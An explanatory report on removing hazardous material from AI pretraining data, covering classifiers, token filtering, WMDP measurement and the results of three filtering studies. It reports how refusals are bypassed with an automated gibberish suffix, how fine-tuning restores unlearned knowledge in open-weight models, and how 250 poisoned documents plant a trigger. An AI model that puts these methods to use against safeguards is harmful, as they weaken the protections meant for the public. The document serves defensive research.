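# Removing harmful content from AI training data: what it can prevent and where it fails

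## What data filtering is and what it would have to guarantee

Data filtering is the removal of selected material from an artificial intelligence (AI) model's training data. Developers filter for many reasons, including quality, privacy and copyright. In safety work, they filter to keep a model from learning things that would help someone build a biological, chemical or digital weapon. A model cannot repeat material it was never trained on, but it can still arrive at a dangerous answer without repeating anything. The value of filtering therefore depends on how much the developer removes and on what a capable model can do with the remaining data.

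### How a model comes to know things

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model goes through a very large body of text, divided into tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more probable. The model learns facts without anyone selecting them, because they improve its predictions. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is better at predicting the text of a travel guide, and it learns virology from virology papers in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied filtering by training models with 6.9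 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each.

The knowledge a model gains from training is spread across its parameters and entangled with other knowledge, so an attempt to change one fact can disturb unrelated ones, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). A training dataset is much easier to edit. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that, before training, a developer can search the dataset and delete from it much as one would with a database. Developers can also do this for models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. For example, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*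 (2026).

The forget domain is the subject a developer wants to keep out of the model, and the retain domain is everything that should stay intact. Recall is the share of the harmful material that a filter catches. Precision is the share of the removed material that is harmful. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because much of the material is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate work as well as serious harm. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) observes that hazardous and benign knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a list of forbidden words will not separate them.

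### Why post-training leaves the knowledge in place

After pretraining, developers use post-training to shape how the model behaves, including teaching it to refuse certain requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training draws them out in a usable form. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove it, so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal, can still bring it out. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Yi-34B two hazardous questions, and it refused both. They then used an automated search to find a string of gibberish to append to each question, and got answers in about 50 steps.

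Machine unlearning alters the parameters of a finished model so that it does badly on the subject it is meant to forget. After Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Yi-34B, the same attack still produced only nonsense after 2,500 steps. But when they unlearned cybersecurity from another model and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller set of cybersecurity text, its score recovered.

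A test by O'Brien and colleagues makes it hard to argue that the new text simply taught the subject afresh. They applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and then fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text. The model quickly regained its knowledge of dual-use biology without being given any of the relevant papers, so it must have retained that knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical account that divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can push the information about it in the output close to zero, but the information in the internal representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder.

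This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen questions and answers, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The publisher of an open-weight model has no control over the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo the existing protections. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo it by changing the model. Filtering is expected to be more tamper resistant because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the study, gives the intuition that a model which does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

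### Knowledge, capability and disposition

"Dangerous" can refer to a model's knowledge, capability or disposition, and filtering affects these very differently. Knowledge consists of facts and methods, such as how the knight moves in chess. Capability is being able to carry out a task, such as beating a decent club player, and a model can recite all the rules of chess but still lose every game. Disposition is being inclined to do something, such as playing to win against a small child when a draw would be kinder. A model that is able to win may still decline to play.

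*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in the request's wording. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which require further training. In those terms, post-training safeguards tend to leave a dangerous capability latent, while filtering aims to make it absent.

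Filtering directly affects what a model knows. It reduces a capability only to the extent that the task depends on the missing knowledge, and it may do little to change dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works well on precise scientific facts because they come from a small subset of documents, and less well on tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack.

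### Three standards of removal

Filtering could be held to any of three standards, each requiring more removal than the last. The weakest is that no remaining document states the dangerous information. A higher standard is that no set of remaining documents implies it, so nobody could derive it by combining individually harmless passages. The strict standard is that a capable researcher couldn't work it out from what remains, even with long effort. If a model trained on data that met the strict standard still produced the information, it would have to have discovered it, rather than remembered it or pieced it together from its training data.

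*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) has an example that shows how much more each stricter standard requires. It defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't know about tigers. The weakest standard requires deleting every description of a tiger. To extend the example, the next standard also requires finding a traveller's memoir that mentions something big and striped among the trees, and a museum label that identifies the same animal as a cat. The strict standard requires removing the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat" themselves, since anyone who has them can combine them. That would also remove concepts needed to understand what a zebra is.

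*Connecting the Dots* (2024) starts from the gap between the weakest standard and the next, which exists because deleting the explicit statements leaves hints scattered across other documents. The boundary between what the documents imply and what would take research to work out is less sharp, because it depends on the reader. A step that is obvious to a specialist may take a student a year, so the same documents could pass for a weak model and fail for a stronger one. There is also no natural place to stop deleting. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with Spiderman. A developer who removes the copyrighted pictures still has photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

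### Five sources of a harmful answer

A harmful output from a filtered model can come from a document that the filter missed, from inference based on the remaining data, from the model's own discovery, from later training, or from material that someone gives the model during use. Deleting pretraining data can affect the first two sources, but the other three need different defences.

The most ordinary way for a filtered model to learn harmful material is from documents the filter missed, and even small amounts matter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned from English documents that occasionally contained a phrase of French, and Rathi and Radford recount that its developers could still get basic French out of it. According to Bogen and colleagues, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because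 the character appears in some of the personal photographs among them. To prevent this, a filter would have to catch nearly all such material, including stray sentences in harmless documents. Even a perfect detector of dangerous text might not be enough. Rathi and Radford note that such detectors are built to find text about a subject, but some passages improve a model's ability in the subject without containing any knowledge of it.

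A model could infer harmful information even if the filter made no mistakes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that a model might put together weapons instructions from seemingly benign scientific literature. A filter would have to remove every set of documents that together imply the answer to block simple combinations, and meet the strict standard to block long derivations.

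A model makes its own discovery when it finds out something that the remaining texts neither state nor imply, through experiment, large-scale search or a new idea. Deleting documents cannot prevent this. Developers would have to limit the model's reasoning or its access to tools and laboratories, or screen its output.

Later training can teach a model the knowledge that filtering kept out. A developer can prevent this by keeping the model's parameters private and controlling what data customers may use for fine-tuning. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, so the main remaining obstacle is the difficulty of obtaining good training material, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be considerable.

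Finally, a user can paste a dangerous document into the prompt, or a model with a search tool can fetch one. Shumailov and colleagues call this return of knowledge "ununlearning", and stress that it works even on a model that never saw the material in training. Blocking it takes continuous screening of prompts, retrieved documents and answers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the document, the person could too, so the model adds limited help. That seems right for a plain recipe, but less so for a technical paper that the person could not follow alone.

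### What WMDP measures

To find out whether a filter has worked, researchers need to measure what the model does not know. A direct test of weapons instructions would have to include those instructions in its answer key. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) avoids this by testing precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. The published version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. For example, one biology question is about which viral vectors (viruses used to carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is also useful knowledge for a gene therapist.

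Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses blindly will score 25% on average. On 1,273 questions, its score would fall within about 2.4 percentage points of that average in 95 cases out of 100. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied unlearning and 29.3% afterwards. By this rough measure, those scores would correspond to knowing about 54% and then about 6% of the answers.

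The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, but it can often do better than that. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The formula would convert that score to 28% of answers known, even though the rule uses no biology. They therefore used two harder versions of the test. One has the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each option separately, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

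Even with the shortcuts gone, WMDP tests knowledge, which is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts in the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also leaves out work with images and software tools, and whether a model would give a would-be attacker useful help at the right moment. Li and colleagues checked their proxy against 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP scores track knowledge more hazardous than the public questions cover, but the unpublished questions also tested knowledge, so they cannot show that the scores track what a model can do.

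Developers who filter data want to rely on low scores, but these can understate what a model can do. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the model's answer is whichever letter it rates most probable immediately after the question, so it has no chance to reason first. A model that fails to recall a fact immediately might still reach it through long reasoning, or with the right textbook chapter in the prompt, yet its score would be close to 25%.

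## How harmful material is found and removed

To build a filter, a developer defines the forget domain, labels some examples of it, and trains a classifier, a program that scores text for how likely it is to belong to that domain. The developer then sets a threshold, removes the text that scores above it, and replaces it with other text. Three projects have published enough detail to trace these steps. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the AI company Anthropic tried on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine, which they chose as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

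### Defining the subject and labelling examples

Researchers have to judge where a forget domain ends. Rathi and Radford focused on information that could be useful in a clinic, so they put virology, human physiology and drug treatments in the forget domain, and psychiatry, public health and childcare in the retain domain. A web page about a measles outbreak could easily contain both kinds of material. O'Brien and colleagues defined their domain by example. They used 24,453 scientific papers from the WMDP forget set, and 66,360 papers on general biology to show the classifier what to keep.

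In all three projects, the test used to evaluate the models also helped shape the filter. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three sets of exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues' forget papers include those the WMDP questions were based on, and Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions. This overlap makes it easy to check whether a filter did what its designers intended. But if the test leaves out a hazard, the filter may miss it too, and the scores will not show it.

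Good labelled examples are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues' initial examples were all scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge on the web can also appear in lectures or news stories. They therefore had a language model rewrite each forget paper three times, as lecture transcripts, exams or articles. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of that model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones.

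### A blocklist followed by a classifier

Running a language model over every document takes a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a word search. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract distinctive scientific terms from 15,231 of the forget papers, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) to "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main pretraining corpus, went into the training data without further checks.

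The rest went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise the subject being filtered out. It reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Even when both stages ran on all the training data, creating and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

On test documents based on scientific papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When the researchers added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. However, the blocklist had already flagged the added pages, so they could reveal false alarms but not misses. The test therefore does not measure how much dangerous material on ordinary web pages gets through by using fewer than two of the listed terms.

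### Comparing classifiers

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. A precision of 58% and a recall of 98% give an F1 of 0.73.

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods. The one that needs the least compute measures how densely a document uses names from a list of dangerous entities. Another compares two language models, one of which was trained on extra harmful text. If that model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one does, the document is probably harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94.

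Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team ran the small model on everything and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Based on a lead of 0.02 in the test on synthetic documents, this should have helped, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written description of harm misses nuances that a classifier can learn from examples. Adding the list of names as a parallel check brought no consistent benefit either, so they settled on the small model alone.

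### Why most removed documents are harmless

An F1 score also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test, and in a real corpus they are likely to be rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 100,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It catches 95,000 harmful documents and misses 5,000, but it also removes about 10 million harmless ones. Less than 1% of what it removes is harmful, and its F1 is 0.02. On a test in which half the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97.

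Adding a second classifier changes these numbers a lot, and whether they rise or fall depends on how the developer combines the two. The figures in the table hold if both classifiers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently.

| Design | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5,000 | 10 million | 0.9% |
| Remove a document only if both flag it | 9,750 | 100,000 | 47% |
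| Remove a document if either flags it | 250 | 20 million | 0.5% |

Removing a document only when both classifiers flag it saves 99% of the harmless documents that a single classifier would remove, but it misses nearly twice as many harmful ones. It takes little extra compute, because the second classifier runs only on the 1% of documents that the first one flagged. Real pairs of classifiers will gain less, because their mistakes are not independent. If one wrongly flags an article about vaccines, the other is likely to flag it too.

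A developer who worries mainly about missing harmful documents might prefer to remove anything that either classifier flags. This would lose only 20 million harmless documents out of a billion, but the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Setting the threshold and replacing what is lost

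A classifier scores how likely a document is to be harmful, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that they used in the last phase of pretraining. With a threshold of 0.5 it would remove 2.02%, and the blocklist alone would remove 9.36%. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 after training models on data filtered at several settings. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because different classifiers can give very different scores to the same document.

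O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, and random samples of the removed text reflect that. They include a Wikipedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that the classifier misclassified translation exercises because they had trained it only on English. Here the errors removed harmless text, but a classifier trained only on English could also miss a dangerous document in French.

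Filtering shrinks the corpus and leaves less scientific text in it, so unless the developer compensates, a filtered model might do worse simply because it had less to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed from the annealing data with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also let training run slightly past one full pass through the data, so that every model saw 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets would be the same size. The replacement documents O'Brien and colleagues used could bring some dangerous material back, because any harmful documents the classifier missed would be among those it approved.

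### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Many documents mix dangerous and harmless text, and a document filter has to keep or remove each one whole. In the web corpus that Rathi and Radford used, their classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents. Their document-level classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, so more than half of all documents contained some medical text but would pass a document filter. In the documents that the filter would remove, only about half the tokens were medical.

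Filtering individual tokens avoids much of this waste, but it requires a label for each token, and such labels are hard to get. Rathi and Radford got them from a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a token, it represents the token internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this list into features. Only a few features are active for any one token, and each feature tends to respond to a recognisable theme. One might respond to any mention of health, and another to research on a single drug.

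The researchers took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, used one language model to describe what each feature responds to, and used another to identify which descriptions were medical. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. They labelled a token as medical if two or more of these features were at least four standard deviations more active than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. Extending the label captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where "catheter" is the only obviously medical word.

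Labelling an entire corpus this way would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used 8.2 million tokens of it to train a smaller classifier. It combines two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words on either side of "virus" determine whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 on web text was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large. Their document-level classifier scored 0.941, but that score measures how well it sorts whole documents, not how much harmless text is in the documents it removes.

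After finding the medical tokens, a developer can keep the model from learning them in two ways. In the sentence "The nurse had to insert the catheter before the ambulance left," those tokens might be "insert the catheter". With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but the training program ignores its predictions for those three words, so the model isn't directly trained to produce them. With replacement, the program also swaps each one for a special "hidden" token, so the model never sees them.

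Loss masking keeps the sentence readable, which helps the model learn from the rest of it. However, the model still has to predict "before the ambulance left", and some idea of what a catheter is may help. It could therefore learn something about medical words from their effect on the harmless words that follow. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. When Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models of the same size, token filtering reduced biology ability less for the same loss of medical ability.

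Token classifiers also made better use of poor labels. Rathi and Radford used a weak classifier to label some text, then trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at the token level but did worse than it at the document level.

### How much a few missed documents matter

GPT-2 learned some French from the very small amount left in its training data after filtering. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report that they removed non-English web pages but still found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text that remained, or 0.025%. Many of the French passages came with a translation, such as an English speaker quoting "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and explaining that it means "I'm not a fool".

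The researchers measured the translations with BLEU, which scores their overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 when translating from French into English, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. The little French left in its training data therefore gave it a weak ability to translate, which became more useful when the task also drew on its strong English. Missed text about a weapon might likewise be more useful to a model that is already good at chemistry.

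The 5,000 missed documents in the worked example would contain at least as much text as the French in GPT-2's training corpus, though they would make up a much smaller share of their own corpus. Documents in the main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used average about 1,200 tokens. At that length, the missed documents would total roughly 6 million tokens, or about 25 megabytes.

Rathi and Radford tested how classification errors affect filtering. Their best classifier already disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. The first few points of extra error made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less and less difference. They also found that they could compensate for a poor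 classifier by lowering its threshold until it caught nearly everything in the forget domain. This also removed a lot of harmless text, and all the models did somewhat worse as a result, but larger models could learn much of the retain domain from what was left.

Random filtering errors are probably easier to deal with than systematic ones. Random errors leave a little material on every topic, whereas a real classifier might miss one topic entirely, and the model could then learn it in full. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with a training signal that pushes a model away from medical text, lists missed subdomains among the problems whose effects it did not test.

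A developer also can't directly count the harmful documents a filter missed, because they looked harmless to the filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a dataset with "0%" unsafe images is only 0% according to the filter that produced it. Models trained on such datasets still generated unsafe images, even when the researchers tried other filters or used real images instead of synthetic ones. With real images, 23.1% of the output was unsafe. Since this happened with every filter they tried, missed images are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the filters could all miss the same kinds of images. The models may also have combined elements of harmless images into unsafe ones.

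### Why a planted trigger is easier to learn than a subject

Research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves, provides striking evidence that a few documents can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

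The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. In a smaller experiment, which trained a model to switch from English to German, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

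The filter in the worked example misses 20 times as many documents as this attack needed, but the model may still not learn the forbidden subject, because a trigger is much easier to learn. All 250 documents teach the same association, while a subject like virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and the missed documents might mention each of them only once or twice. The attacker also writes the documents to teach that association, using a phrase that is unlikely to mean anything else in the training data. Finally, the behaviour requires hardly any new knowledge. Producing gibberish requires none, and the model in the German experiment was already halfway through its training and had presumably picked up some German. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours would need more data.

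The finding that clean text offers little protection probably does carry over. If a model can learn a fact from a certain number of documents, adding documents about other things may not prevent that. A filter with a fixed recall would then become less safe as datasets grow. With ten times as many documents in the same mix, the filter in the example would miss 50,000 hazardous ones instead of 5,000. Recall also counts all misses equally, although one missed laboratory protocol could matter more than a thousand missed news stories.

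Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something. Rathi and Radford rely on this when they suggest filtering aggressively and letting a large model recover harmless subjects from the remaining text. The same ability could help the model learn a dangerous subject from documents the filter missed. In their experiments, on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger ones.

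## What filtering did to language models trained from scratch

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and comparing their test results. O'Brien, Chen, Rathi and their co-authors all did this with the filters described above. Their filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered ones on the removed subject and about the same on most other subjects. The size of the drop depends heavily on the test. All of these models are much weaker than the ones companies now offer.

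### Biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with a "strong filter" model and a "weak filter" model. For both filtered models, they used the blocklist alone on the first 500 billion tokens, which removed 8.42% of the documents. In the final 50 billion tokens, the strong filter again removed every document the blocklist flagged, while the weak filter removed only those the classifier also flagged. The researchers added scientific text to this final phase, aiming for the unfiltered model to score above 50% on the WMDP biology questions, high enough for a drop to be visible.

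| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| WMDP biology, 868 harder-to-guess questions | 43% | 34% | 35% |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 56% | 56% | 56% |
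| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47% | 54% | 47% |

The full WMDP test shows the largest drop, but it measures knowledge poorly. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 55% when the researchers showed it only the answer options, which is higher than their own unfiltered model scored with the questions. On the 405 questions they classed as guessable, the weak filter lowered the score from 73% to 57% and the strong filter lowered it to 49%. Part of the drop on the full test may therefore come from worse guessing.

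On the 868 remaining questions, the filtered models scored 34% and 35%. A model that guessed would score within about 3 points of 25% in 95 cases out of 100, so these models did better than guessing. When the researchers presented each option separately, the scores fell to 27% and 24%, which is no better than chance. A likely reason is that a model that sees all four options can use general biology to rule some out.

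A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers ran their blocklist over a set of about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, then fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on the set. Both models gained only about 2 points on the harder questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

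Removing more documents made little difference. The researchers also tried the two remaining combinations of filters. All four filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on the harder questions, and between 24% and 27% when the answer options were presented separately.

The general tests show little damage. The model trained with the strong filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, and the one trained with the weak filter scored 7 points higher on LAMBADA. Removing virology papers would not obviously improve LAMBADA scores. The gain might come from the replacement documents or from chance, since the researchers trained only one model with each filter. If a score can move by 7 points for unknown reasons, a real loss of one or two points would be hard to detect.

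### How a drop of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced harmful capabilities by 33%. Accuracy on their WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. They get 33% by counting only the part of the score above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

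This is a reasonable way to measure the effect, because no filter can be expected to push a model's score below chance. However, even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. By the rough formula given earlier for WMDP, it could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. Each score has an error of 0.4 points, so if the errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be from 28% to 39%. The researchers also chose their threshold after seeing how several settings did on these tests, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

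On the full biology test, the same calculation gives a reduction of 42% for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter and 46% for their strong filter. When the options are presented separately, the same weakly filtered model's figure doubles to 84%, so these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which test they come from.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general exam questions, chemistry and biology questions, prose or code. Results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds but hurt at others. The researchers describe their model only as medium-sized.

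### Models that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which let them study how the effect of filtering changes with scale. At each size, they trained four models: one on unfiltered text, one with document filtering, and two with token filtering, of which one used loss masking and the other replacement. They used a collection of educational web pages because even their largest model did poorly on medical questions when trained on ordinary web text.

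Only the largest models could answer questions well enough to be worth testing. After filtering, these models scored around chance on medical exam questions from both India and the United States. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and neither kind of filtering noticeably affected other subjects.

The researchers also asked these models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and three or four times less relevant and coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave cancer or heart disease as the cause of dry lips. Answers to non-medical requests were about as good as without filtering.

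These free-form answers are useful evidence because a model cannot get them right by eliminating options. They also show that the models, lacking this knowledge, often gave false medical information in fluent sentences instead of admitting that they didn't know.

### Effective compute slowdown

Most of the evidence on scale comes from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Because differences in loss are hard to interpret, Rathi and Radford convert them into effective compute slowdown, which shows how much of the computing used to train a filtered model did not improve its predictions of medical text.

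The researchers train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against training compute. The points follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same proportion. They then measure a filtered model's loss on medical text and use the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount.

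Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers an unfiltered model's medical loss by 10%. An unfiltered model trained with 10 units of compute has a loss of 2.47, one with 100 units has 2.22, and one with 1,000 units has 2.00. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units also has a loss of 2.47, it predicts medical text only as well as the unfiltered model that used 10 units. The filtered model's slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100.

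For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token replacement. They increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly as the square of model size, and the slowdowns can be converted to equivalent model sizes. With a slowdown of 30, the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model has only about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in their comparison, so the exact figure depends on whether the power law still holds at that size.

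Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. In the example above, its loss would be only 1.5 times as high as the unfiltered model's. With a slowdown of 30, it would be 1.17 times as high.

The measure also favours token filtering, because it is based on loss on the medical words themselves, which token filtering stops a model from learning to produce. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for loss masking. Some of the 7,000-fold slowdown may therefore reflect a model that is unused to writing "catheter", as well as one that doesn't know what a catheter is for. The exam questions and free-form answers matter for this reason, though the researchers could use them only at the largest model size. An attacker would also need far less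 training to restore the knowledge than the slowdown suggests.

### Tests on other subjects and larger models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. Several studies published later in 2026 tested whether this holds elsewhere.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a way to build one model with removable parts, but they also trained data-filtered models for comparison. Their corpus consisted of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each making up 0.25% of the total. For the scaling experiment, they kept the virology collection and removed the other three.

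They report a compute ratio, which is close to the inverse of a slowdown. If a filtered model has a compute ratio of 0.4 on some subject, it predicts text on that subject as well as the unfiltered model did 40% of the way through its training. A perfect filter would give 0 on the removed subjects and 1 on everything else. As the models grew, the ratio on the removed subjects kept falling, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed about the same. This is evidence that the trend also holds in subjects closer to real hazards than general medicine. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and measured only loss.

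*DETER* also tested the filtering of medical content, using models of up to 1 billion parameters, and found a less consistent pattern. The researchers measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted the correct answers to medical questions. Document filtering raised the loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest. Token filtering raised it by 2.39 in the smallest and 3.04 in the largest, but part of that difference may come from the larger share of tokens removed for the largest model. Among models of up to 521 million parameters, for which the share was constant, the effect still grew slightly with size, from 2.39 to 2.61.

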